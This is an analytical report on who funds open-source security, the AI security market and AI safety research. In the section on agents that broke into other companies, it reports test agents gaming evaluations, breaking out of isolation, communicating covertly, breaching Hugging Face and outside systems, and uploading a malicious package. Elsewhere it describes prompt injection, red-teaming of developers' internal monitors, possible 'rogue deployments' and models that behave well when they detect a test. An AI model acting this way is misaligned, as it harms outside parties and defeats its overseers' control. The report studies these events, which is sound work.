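Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, pays people to maintain and improve open-source code that the economy depends on, without waiting for an emergency. Its budget in 2023 and 2024 was between €10 million and €20 million a year, more than Alpha-Omega spent in 2025, though that budget covers more than security. The agency has paid for work on Log4j, and the PHP Foundation credits it with funding a security audit of PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use.

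A government is better placed than a company to fund this work because it can count the benefit to every firm and household in the country. But the rest of the world can use the improved code without paying Germany anything. If more countries shared the cost, more of the benefit would go to those who pay. The Open Source Initiative's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports a European fund on the German model.

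### AI-generated reports and the grants of March 2026

AI has made it much cheaper to look for flaws, but somebody still has to check each report and write the repair. At first the main problem was worthless reports, which were so common that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project cURL, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in January 2026. By the spring, more of the reports were real. The number of security reports and enquiries sent to OpenSSL rose from about nine a month to about 70 by August, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers therefore face the same overload as the analysts at the National Vulnerability Database, but many maintainers are volunteers. Those who run large projects ranked burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey described in *AI slop is piling up highest on the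 biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave a total of $12.5 million to help maintainers deal with the reports. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. AWS gave $2.5 million, explaining that its own cloud services are built on open-source projects. Several of the donors also sell the AI models that people use to find flaws, so they are voluntarily paying for a little of the work that their products create for maintainers.

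The $12.5 million is about 0.005 percent of what customers will spend on security in 2026. The comparison is inexact, because the $12.5 million is a single round of grants that projects may spend over several years, while the market figure is annual spending on products and services. Even if the companies gave the same amount every year, it would still be a tiny fraction of the market. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, said in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem, and that maintainers also needed practical help sorting the reports.

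Alpha-Omega has since tried to provide that help. Its *SEIRs* describes 26 security engineers working in 11 open-source communities, including those behind Linux and the programming languages Rust and PHP. The programme began in May 2026 with six-month terms and has been renewed once. One of its teams works with the volunteers who secure Drupal, a program for running websites. Drupal published 256 security warnings between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months, which is evidence that the extra staff were badly needed. But the staff are temporary, and security reports will probably keep coming after the second term ends.

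People who report flaws can also do more of the checking themselves. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects, and sent them privately. This is more work for the sender and much less for the maintainer.

### Companies that sell safer copies

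Businesses pay a good deal to protect themselves from flaws in open-source code. Companies such as Snyk, Sonatype and Black Duck sell scanners that list the open-source components in a customer's software and warn about known flaws. Snyk alone passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue in 2024. That figure includes revenue from tools that check customers' own code, but it is more than 50 times what Alpha-Omega spent in 2025. Sellers can limit these warnings to subscribers, but the fees do not necessarily pay anyone to repair the components.

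Some companies now sell the repairs as well. In May 2026 IBM (2026) and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Project Lightwell, a $5 billion commitment backed by more than 20,000 engineers. Techzine's *IBM and Red Hat invest $5 billion* explains that customers can report flaws and receive tested repairs, including for code unrelated to Red Hat's own products. When the project launched commercially, Red Hat offered more than 6,500 repaired and digitally signed packages.

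The $5 billion is 400 times the March grants. Announcements like this may count staff and work that a company would have paid for anyway, so the true gap is probably smaller. IBM expects to earn the money back from customers, whereas the donors to Alpha-Omega can't charge anyone. If IBM also sends its fixes to the original projects, all users benefit, and customers may still pay IBM for the testing and the signature.

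AI seems to be creating more of these customers. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had used AI to find flaws they were not equipped to fix. Chainguard benefits from this demand because it sells hardened versions of open-source software. It also leads a coalition called Athena, which had produced more than 2,000 fixes across 500 projects by June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Athena plans to rebuild affected software in hardened form before the flaws become public, which would give users of those versions a head start.

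A rival coalition, Akrites, is closer to a shared fund. The Linux Foundation launched it in June 2026 with more than 20 founding members, including AI companies, banks and sellers of security scanners. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reports that each member has to pay a fee and lend one to ten engineers. Akrites also plans to look after important software that no longer has a maintainer, according to Converge Digest. Compulsory contributions stop members from leaving the work to one another, but the engineers' repairs are meant to go to the original projects, where companies that haven't joined can use them too. Akrites got its first money from Alpha-Omega, so it has not yet shown that fees can sustain it.

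### When a large firm pays for everyone

Suppose an audit of a popular library costs $1 million and would save its users $100 million in expected losses. If 10,000 firms share the benefit equally, each gains $10,000 and none will pay for the audit alone. But if one firm gets 5 percent of the benefit, it gains $5 million and should pay for the whole audit, even though the rest of the benefit goes to others.

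Google's Project Zero is roughly this kind of case. Google announced the team in July 2014, three months after Heartbleed became public, and pays its researchers to look for unknown flaws in widely used software, including products from Apple and Microsoft. The team normally gives the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. Google has a large stake in other companies' software because its customers use that software to reach Google's services. In 2009, intruders broke into Google through a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The team's reputation also helps Google recruit skilled researchers.

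Many organisations, rather than one company, fund Let's Encrypt through donations. It issues the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections, which let a browser check that it has reached the right site. Website owners used to buy these certificates, but many small sites did without, partly because encryption mostly protects their visitors. The Internet Security Research Group, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, began giving certificates away in 2015. Software does nearly all the work, so issuing another certificate costs almost nothing. The group says it has issued more than seven billion and received donations from tens of thousands of people. Companies that make browsers or carry web traffic have been among its main backers, and they benefit when the whole web is encrypted.

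Companies with a lot to lose don't always pay, though. Kamp asked companies to pay him to work on Varnish, a free program that helps websites deliver pages faster. Only one of the big corporations that relied on it contributed, and smaller firms kept the project going. He thought that the head of a small company was more likely to know which free software it used, while in a large one the request never reached anyone who could approve it. Project Zero and Let's Encrypt didn't have this problem because senior people at large technology companies already understood the need for the work and had chosen to do it.

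Large firms also pay their own staff to work on open-source projects, as Oracle does with OpenSSL. This tends to work best for code that is central to the firm's products. Thousands of firms may depend on a small component like XZ without any of them making it a priority.

### Whether the Cyber Resilience Act changes who pays

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes companies that sell digital products in Europe responsible for the security of the whole product, including any open-source code inside it. They will have to check the components they use and provide security updates for at least five years in most cases. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover. The main duties apply from December 2027. Volunteers who publish code without selling it are exempt, and foundations that support commercially useful projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

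This gives manufacturers a much stronger reason to care about the components they use, but it doesn't require them to pay the people who maintain those components. A manufacturer could buy a scanner, repair its own copy of the code, or switch to a supplier like Lightwell. Sellers of those services will probably gain the most, much as sellers of web application firewalls gained from the payment card rules.

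The law also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to tell whoever maintains it and, if the manufacturer has written a fix, to share the code. That should make some private fixes public. It will also give maintainers more reports and proposed changes to review, but the law provides no money for that work.

The law may still help projects that have something to sell. A manufacturer that must support a product for five years may need fixes for an old version of a library long after its developers have stopped maintaining it, and the OpenSSL Corporation already sells such fixes. A volunteer like Collin, who has no company and no time to start one, would find it hard to earn an income from the extra demand.

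## What AI customers buy now and what prompts them

Most companies that use AI, like most that use open-source code, build on something another organisation made. They can't change how a developer trained a model, but they can buy products that limit what the model does on their own systems. Gartner calls this market "securing AI". It estimates 2026 spending at about $2.8 billion, 83 percent more than in 2025, and forecasts almost $4.8 billion for 2027 and almost $7.7 billion for 2028.

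| Millions of US dollars | 2026 | 2027 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 | 67.5% |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 | 73.0% |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 | 68.0% |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 | 70.9% |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 | 67.5% |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 | 68.7% |

The 2026 total is about 1.1 percent of the $247.5 billion that Gartner forecasts customers will spend on all information security, as reported by Software Strategies Blog. Customers will spend about seven times as much on firewalls as on securing AI. Almost half the money for securing AI is in the "other" row, which Gartner does not break down, so the four named products account for only about $1.5 billion.

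Forecasts for such a new market are not very reliable. In about 2024, McKinsey's *The cybersecurity provider's next opportunity* put the market at $122 million and forecast that it would reach $255 million by 2027. Gartner's figure for 2027 is almost 19 times as high. The gap probably comes partly from growth that McKinsey did not foresee and partly from the two firms counting different products.

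### What the products do

Application security protects AI programs that a company runs itself. If a bank's chatbot can look up customers' accounts, an attacker might tell it to ignore its instructions and reveal somebody else's balance, or hide that request in a document the chatbot will read. This attack, called prompt injection, resembles SQL injection but is harder to prevent. Programmers can make a database treat whatever a visitor types as plain data, but a language model receives its instructions and the visitor's text together and may treat the text as instructions. Application security products test the chatbot against known attacks before launch, then screen its inputs and outputs once customers are using it.

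Usage control covers how a company's own staff use AI. An employee may paste a confidential contract into a free chatbot that the company never approved, a practice known as shadow AI. Usage control products show which AI services employees are using, and can block a service or stop certain data from reaching it.

A governance platform is mostly a record-keeping system. It lists the company's AI systems, who is responsible for each, and which risk assessments have been completed. Without one, a company that has to answer an auditor's questions about 200 AI systems would need to keep these records in a very large spreadsheet.

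A gateway sits between a company's programs and the AI models they use. It checks which programs may use which models, limits how much they spend, and keeps a log. If an AI agent starts making thousands of unexpected requests, the gateway can cut it off.

These four products fit the purchase tests well because each mainly protects the company that pays for it, and the seller can withhold it from companies that don't pay. A gateway might also stop a customer's agent from attacking a stranger, but most buyers will care more about their own files and bills. None of the products changes the model. If a model has learned to pursue aims its developer never intended, a customer can restrict the model's access but cannot retrain it.

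Some people in the security industry think this market shouldn't need to be so large. Venture in Security's 2023 essay *We have already failed to secure AI* argued that the growing number of AI security companies was a sign of failure, because AI developers should have built the protection in. It compared this to building houses that can't survive an earthquake and hoping another firm will persuade the owners to strengthen them. Amazon took years to make its cloud storage private by default, and in the meantime many customers accidentally left their files open to the internet.

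The argument is strong for protections that every customer needs. But an AI developer can't know which of a hospital's employees should see which patient records, so somebody still has to set those limits for each customer. The essay acknowledges this and describes such work as the proper job of security companies. Sales of products that make up for weaknesses in the models are less dependable, because a developer's next release could remove the need for them.

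### Security companies are buying the start-ups

Many of these products came from start-ups, which large security companies have been buying since 2024. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* gives the prices of the Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Pangea deals in the table. The Lakera price is from kenhuangus's *Agentic AI Security*. The last two prices are from Deutscher's *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) and Otto's *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (2026).

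| Year | Buyer | Start-up | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | About $500 million |
| 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | $300 million |
| 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| 2026 | CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI and Dreadnode | $495 million |
| 2026 | F5 | Zenity | About $700 million |

The six deals total about $2.9 billion, slightly more than customers will spend on securing AI in all of 2026. F5 only announced its purchase on 4 December, and some of the other prices are estimates or come from press reports. Even so, the buyers clearly expect much larger sales later.

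They also expect to sell the start-ups' products to their existing customers. According to Forrester's table of deals, Palo Alto Networks wanted Protect AI for a new product in its Prisma range, CrowdStrike wanted Pangea to add AI protection to its Falcon software, and Cisco wanted to add checks on AI models to its cloud security service. F5 plans to combine its control over network traffic with Zenity's information about what an agent is doing to block malicious instructions.

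This is a sensible way to reach buyers. McKinsey found that customers wanted to secure their AI through their existing suppliers if those suppliers could do it. Gartner expects large companies to keep buying the start-ups that sell application security and usage control. It also expects them to lead in governance platforms and gateways by adding AI features to their existing products. Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole, interviewed by Zorz (2026) in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms*, also expects some of these products to become features of other products.

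Antivirus software similarly became part of endpoint protection. When AI protection is sold as part of a larger product, a customer may get it as one line in a contract renewal, which makes it easier to buy but harder to judge. Spending on it will also become harder to measure, because one price will cover the whole bundle.

The buying continued through the second half of 2026. In August, Fortinet, another large firewall maker, made a deal for Virtue AI (Kerravala, 2026, *Fortinet's Virtue AI acquisition rebalances the agentic AI security equation*). In September, Palo Alto Networks confirmed one more AI security purchase (Coker, 2026, *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*). In October, Proofpoint agreed to pay $6.3 billion for Varonis, partly to improve its AI security, according to Coker's next monthly roundup. That is more than twice the combined price of the six deals in the table, but Varonis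 is an established data security company, and much of the price must be for business that has little to do with AI.

AI developers have started buying security firms too. OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it would buy Promptfoo, which tests AI agents for security flaws (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Anthropic bought a cybersecurity start-up in October. A leading developer is potentially one of the biggest customers for testing, but once it owns a testing company, it has less reason to hire another.

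### What clients will pay for

Harriet Farlow tried to sell AI security before most companies had heard of it. She founded Mileva Security Labs in Australia in 2023 to raise awareness of the subject, but she says raising awareness "didn't lend to a very good business model" (UNSW BusinessThink, *Harriet Farlow's AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership*). She was telling people to care about something unfamiliar, and the only evidence for it was classified.

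Few organisations wanted to pay for advice about highly capable AI systems, but they would pay for help with privacy, compliance and their reputations. The company found work by presenting AI security in those terms. According to the profile, businesses were finally paying attention two and a half years after she started.

One founder's experience is weak evidence, and a better-known firm might have found customers sooner. But others in the industry describe similar concerns. In Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* (2026), Sherrod DeGrippo of Palo Alto Networks says companies are asking what AI agents should be allowed to do, how to identify and log them, and who is accountable for them. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace, another security company, says many security teams are still working out what counts as an AI risk.

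These concerns differ from AI safety, even though the word "safe" is used for both. *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* (Kitson, 2026) reports a Proofpoint survey in which about 85 percent of security chiefs called the safe use of AI assistants and automation a top priority for the next two years. They are responsible for their own companies, so for most of them "safe" probably means that an assistant will not leak data or let in an intruder. In *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026), GuidePoint's security chief, Gary Brickhouse, says that many teams are spending what they have on preventing the most catastrophic outcomes, but he too is talking about catastrophes for a company.

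Compliance money could still help AI safety indirectly. It pays for training, and some people who learn on the job to attack and defend AI systems may later move to harder problems. Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens.

### AI agents that broke into other companies

Earlier buyers learned from attacks how much damage a security failure could do, and AI had its own alarming failures in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, by exploiting software flaws and using stolen log-in details (Zhang and Colby, *The New Security Agenda*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent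 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Zhang and Colby write that the agents were trying to get the answers to their tests. METR thought the agents were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. In either case, another company's experiment caused a break-in at Hugging Face.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta also reported that its models breached outside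 websites during tests, according to Axios.

These incidents give two groups a reason to spend money. Companies that might be attacked next can buy ordinary security, such as faster repairs, better identity checks and closer monitoring, which helps against both human intruders and programs. AI developers can isolate their tests properly and watch their agents more closely. This work is on their own systems, and their own staff may do most of it.

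A hospital hit by ransomware can buy a backup system and be better protected the next day, but a bank that reads about Hugging Face can't buy better isolation for OpenAI's tests. If the bank is a large enough customer, it could ask for proof of that isolation before signing a contract, much as companies ask their suppliers for SOC 2 reports. But this would mostly benefit others, since OpenAI's tests are far more likely to harm someone other than the bank.

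Attacks on companies' own AI systems are a more direct reason to buy. More than 20 percent of organisations in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes, at 27 percent each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins. The companies could have prevented many of these breaches with the kinds of security products they already buy.

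### A lawsuit and two sets of subpoenas

Enforcement could make AI developers pay for some of the harm they do to others. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A month earlier, the FTC had confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

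A large judgment against OpenAI could push every leading developer to spend more on preventing such incidents, because each would expect to pay for any future incident of its own. The compensation law had much the same effect in the worked example. Anthropic has said that the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

Enforcement can also create customers for testing firms. A settlement could require an AI developer to get regular outside testing, much as ChoicePoint's settlement with the FTC required outside audits. The only complaint and investigation so far have not produced such an order.

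The FTC is relying on its existing power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. That power covers almost any business, so a software company that exaggerates the safety of its AI product has some reason to worry too. But the agency can investigate only a few companies at a time, and it has started with two of the most prominent.

### Who has to report AI incidents

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require leading AI developers to report serious incidents. The table describes the laws as adopted.

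| Law | Who must report | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days | An anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The office's annual report |
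| The EU's AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No general duty to publish incident reports |

All three laws also require the developers to assess and manage serious risks, and the two American laws require large developers to publish their plans. A reader can therefore find a company's promises more easily than information about what went wrong.

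SB 53's "critical safety incidents" mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, but they also include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not count. The public learned about the incidents of summer 2026 largely from the companies and METR, and might have learned much less if it had depended on these laws.

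California's breach-disclosure law required companies of every kind to notify the victims. An AI developer's report under SB 53 goes only to a government office, so it has little direct effect on the developer's sales. The law's strictest duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so for developers that face them, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

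The number of firms covered may matter even more for the market. If 15 developers came under these laws and each paid outside suppliers $20 million a year for testing and audits, the total would be $300 million, about a tenth of what customers will spend on securing AI in 2026. The payment card rules apply to about 5 million small American merchants, and if each spent only $500 a year on compliance, the total would be $2.5 billion.

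Small merchants also have to buy most of what they need because they can't employ a security specialist, while a leading AI developer can hire people who know its models better than any outsider does. McKinsey estimated that even ordinary companies spent about 35 percent of their security budgets on their own staff.

Work done in-house can still make AI safer, even though no security company makes a sale. A developer that hires 100 researchers to look for dangerous behaviour may learn more than it would from a consultant, but outsiders have to trust the developer's account of what those researchers found.

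Other parts of the EU's AI Act would reach many more firms. They require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies could buy much of this from sellers of governance platforms. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying these rules, in some cases until December 2027 or later. The rules also might not have a large effect despite their broad reach, since even the breach-disclosure laws seem to have changed companies' spending only modestly.

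### Whether budgets moved after the summer of 2026

Security leaders were already focusing on AI before July. When ETR (2026) surveyed 517 of them in March 2026, protection for generative AI had overtaken cloud security as their top budget priority. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) surveyed 302 security chiefs that month and found that AI and compliance requirements were making security spending grow faster than expected. But fewer than 20 percent had adopted tools to monitor shadow AI or detect prompt injection.

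In the spring of 2026, Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. The release worried many companies, and they began preparing for criminals to get something similar. In May, IBM's researchers went back to organisations that had taken part in their breach study. They found that 85 percent planned to increase security spending after learning what the most advanced models could do, compared with 64 percent that had planned an increase after suffering a breach.

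That comparison may overstate the effect of the news. Of the 456 organisations that answered in May, 356 had heard of such models. If the 85 percent applies only to those 356, it is about two-thirds of everyone who answered, very close to the share that planned to spend more after a breach. Both figures also measure planned rather than actual spending, and IBM sells what the organisations planned to buy.

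Surveys published after the incidents differ on how much money was available. In August, Axios described security leaders who had bigger budgets but could not decide what to buy. A month later, the research firm IANS published a survey of 500 American security executives, 55 percent of whom had kept their budgets flat or cut them (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). Average spending rose 5 percent, only slightly more than the 4 percent of the year before (Jones, 2026, *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*).

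AI was the most popular use for new money in the IANS survey, at 69 percent. The main uses IANS found included automating security work and improving identity management. A security team can therefore spend "AI money" on a program that sorts its own alerts without protecting the chatbot that the sales department launched.

This may explain a claim by Chris Schueler, who runs the security services company Cyderes, in *'Not One' CISO Has Disclosed Getting More Budget To Secure AI* (Alspach, 2026). He says that he asked every security chief he met over three months how much extra money they had received to secure AI, and that none had received any. The attack on Hugging Face happened during those months. His sample is informal and his company would gain from bigger budgets, but the security chiefs had no obvious reason to mislead him.

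Gartner's 83 percent growth and Schueler's answer can both be right if companies are moving money within their security budgets. A security chief with a flat budget might drop an old $100,000 product and spend the money on AI usage control. The AI security market would grow by $100,000, and total security spending would not change. Even before the incidents, Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* found that nearly 90 percent of security chiefs in retail and hospitality expected to spend more on AI-related security, often by taking the money from something else.

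Spending plans for 2027 look more generous. Zhang and Colby surveyed 100 security chiefs at companies with more than 1,000 employees and found that 87 percent expected higher spending, mainly because of AI-enabled attacks and their own use of AI. Zhang and Colby write for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, so they have an interest in the answer. The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that buyers at big companies have raised planned spending on monitoring employees' use of AI and on AI models that find software flaws. Geller's *Companies spending more on cybersecurity but still struggling with AI oversight* (2026) reports that employees still use unapproved tools even where budgets are growing.

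None of these surveys separates the effect of the summer's incidents from the effects of Mythos or of companies' growing use of AI. There is no good evidence yet that the incidents changed budgets. A convincing test would compare companies that were especially exposed to such incidents with similar companies that were not, as Hajizada and colleagues did for ransomware.

Gartner's September forecast suggests that any early effect was small. It came out after the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's four disclosures, yet Gartner raised only its growth rate for firewalls, and did so because of quantum computing. But forecasters may wait for sales figures before reacting to news, and many companies were still working on their 2027 budgets that autumn.

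## Which AI safety work customers can be expected to fund

Most of what Gartner counts as "securing AI" protects the company that buys it. AI safety also includes work that mainly benefits other people. The four purchase tests should help predict which kinds of safety work will find customers, and the table applies them to eight. The answers are judgements, and the last column is a guess about where more money could come from.

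| Work | Does the buyer bear the loss? | Does the buyer keep the benefit? | Does a rule or contract require it? | Can the buyer judge quality? | Main payers now | Likeliest source of more money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and monitoring for deployed systems | Yes | Mostly | Sometimes | Partly | Companies that use AI | The same companies |
| Security testing of AI products | Mostly | Mostly | Sometimes | Partly | AI developers and companies that use AI | The same companies |
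| Audits and compliance tools | Partly | Yes | Often | Poorly | Companies that need to reassure customers | The same companies, if rules spread |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Partly | Partly | For the largest developers | With difficulty | AI developers and donors | Developers, if laws require outside tests |
| Interpretability | Partly | Partly | No | With difficulty | AI developers, donors and governments | The same three |
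| Alignment research | Partly | Partly | No | Poorly | AI developers and donors | Donors, governments or a levy |
| Shared incident databases | Rarely | No | No | Partly | Donors and partner institutions | Governments or a levy |
| Open-source testing tools | Partly | No | No | Partly | AI developers and governments | Large users and support contracts |

### Protection that customers already buy

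A company whose coding agent deletes its database loses its own data, so it has a good reason to pay for filters and monitoring. *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026) reports that HiddenLayer will use the money to improve the protection it sells to businesses, including protection for coding agents. The funding shows that investors expect businesses to buy this protection, though it isn't evidence of sales.

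AI developers need to monitor agents too, because their own staff use powerful ones. They pay for the monitoring themselves, but donors have paid for some of the outside checks on it. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week attempt by one of its staff to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, so neither developer paid it for this work.

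Security testing of AI products is also selling well. *Schwartz* (Dina, 2026) reports that Alice, an Israeli company, attacks models for Anthropic, Google and the Canadian developer Cohere to find their weaknesses. Alice raised $140 million in August 2026, and Globes' *Israeli AI security co Alice raises $140m* puts its annual recurring revenue at almost $100 million. Some of that revenue probably comes from its older business of finding harmful content on online platforms. Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, says there are infinite ways to break an AI. This claim helps him sell testing, but it is also a reason not to put much trust in a test that finds no weaknesses.

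Companies buy audits mainly because somebody else wants proof. Lovable earned an AIUC-1 certificate in 2026, which helps it win approval from corporate purchasing departments. Demand for such certificates should grow as more customers and regulators ask for them. But a company that only needs the certificate has little reason to pay for a strict examination, as the trade in SOC 2 reports shows.

### Tests for dangerous capabilities

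Some safety tests look for abilities that could do great harm, such as breaking into computers, helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Most companies that use a model wouldn't order such a test, since the harm would probably fall on somebody else. The developer has more reason to, because it could face lawsuits and lose the public's trust. Laws in California, New York and the EU also require the largest developers to assess serious risks.

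Some developers do pay outside companies to test their models. Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are customers of Irregular, another Israeli company, which tests how people might use models for cyberattacks or fraud. Its founders began by offering to solve the developers' problems for free. They told CTech that in 2025 the company signed several contracts worth at least $1 million each and made a profit (*We’re aiming to build the next Palo Alto Networks or CrowdStrike*, 2026).

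But Irregular's customers could not easily judge the quality of its tests. A fault in its test set-up led to the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, and also affected OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular that left the test machines open to the internet, and Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular had warned all four developers in late July, but they disclosed the problem separately, Google last (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). An ordinary company has little chance of spotting a fault like this if all four developers, which employ some of the world's best AI specialists, could miss it.

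METR does similar work but relies on donors, apart from free access to the developers' models and a small contract with the European AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, nearly as much as the $80 million that investors have put into Irregular.

Donors can pay for findings that a client might prefer to keep private. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people knowing. The public gets most of the benefit of learning this. But METR still needs the developers' permission to examine their internal models.

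### Interpretability and alignment research

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. It might one day show why a model gave a false answer, or whether it was hiding something. A bank that rents a chatbot can't do much with this research because it usually has no access to the model's internals. Developers can use the research to find and fix faults, so they do some of it themselves.

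Governments and charities also fund AI safety research. AI Forge, an American programme run by DARPA and the National Science Foundation, funds university research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems. Its latest call, with a deadline of 6 November 2026, offered one-year awards of about $1.5 million each, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, also asked for interpretability proposals in spring 2026 but had announced no winners by 1 November.

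Alignment research has a much larger donor. In 2024, Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

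The public programmes are smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, or about £450,000 each. Companies and charities also contribute to it, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI announced the same gift as $7.5 million. At that exchange rate, the whole round was worth about $36 million, less than a quarter of Resolution's grant.

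Manifund lists 13 funders of AI safety whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. The 2026 total is about two-thirds of what Gartner expects customers to spend on securing AI. It is a rough figure because some money appears twice, some goes to other causes, and grants may cover several years. Even so, relative to the size of the market, donors give far more to AI safety than to open-source security.

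More than half of the $1.85 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, so the field shares some of the weakness of CVE, which relies on a single government contract. Future donations may depend heavily on the value of OpenAI and Anthropic shares. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that a fall in those shares could cut the money for checking AI companies just when it was needed most. METR can't accept donations from employees of the leading AI companies, so it would have to turn down some of this new money anyway.

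Developers' own budgets are harder to compare. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment and safety research, but there is no public total for the industry. A total would be hard to calculate because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, can make the model both safer and easier to sell.

### How far alignment research resembles cryptography

Cryptography and alignment research both produce knowledge that competitors can copy, and both rely on failed attacks as evidence, which is hard to sell. Cryptography needed public money for much of its early work, which suggests that alignment research will need grants for a long time, even if AI companies make a great deal of money from its results.

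A cipher, however, works the same way whether or not anyone is attacking it. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, compare AI models to malicious programs that behave harmlessly when they detect signs of a test environment. A model might do the same, in which case five failed attempts to make it misbehave would be much weaker evidence than five failed attacks on a cipher.

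Alignment research can also cost more. A mathematician can attack a cipher using its published description, but many alignment experiments require a powerful model and a lot of computing. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets. In October 2026 the chip maker Nvidia promised computing that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to Manifund. (Mathematicians may still be useful. Coefficient Giving has approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading ones to work on AI safety.)

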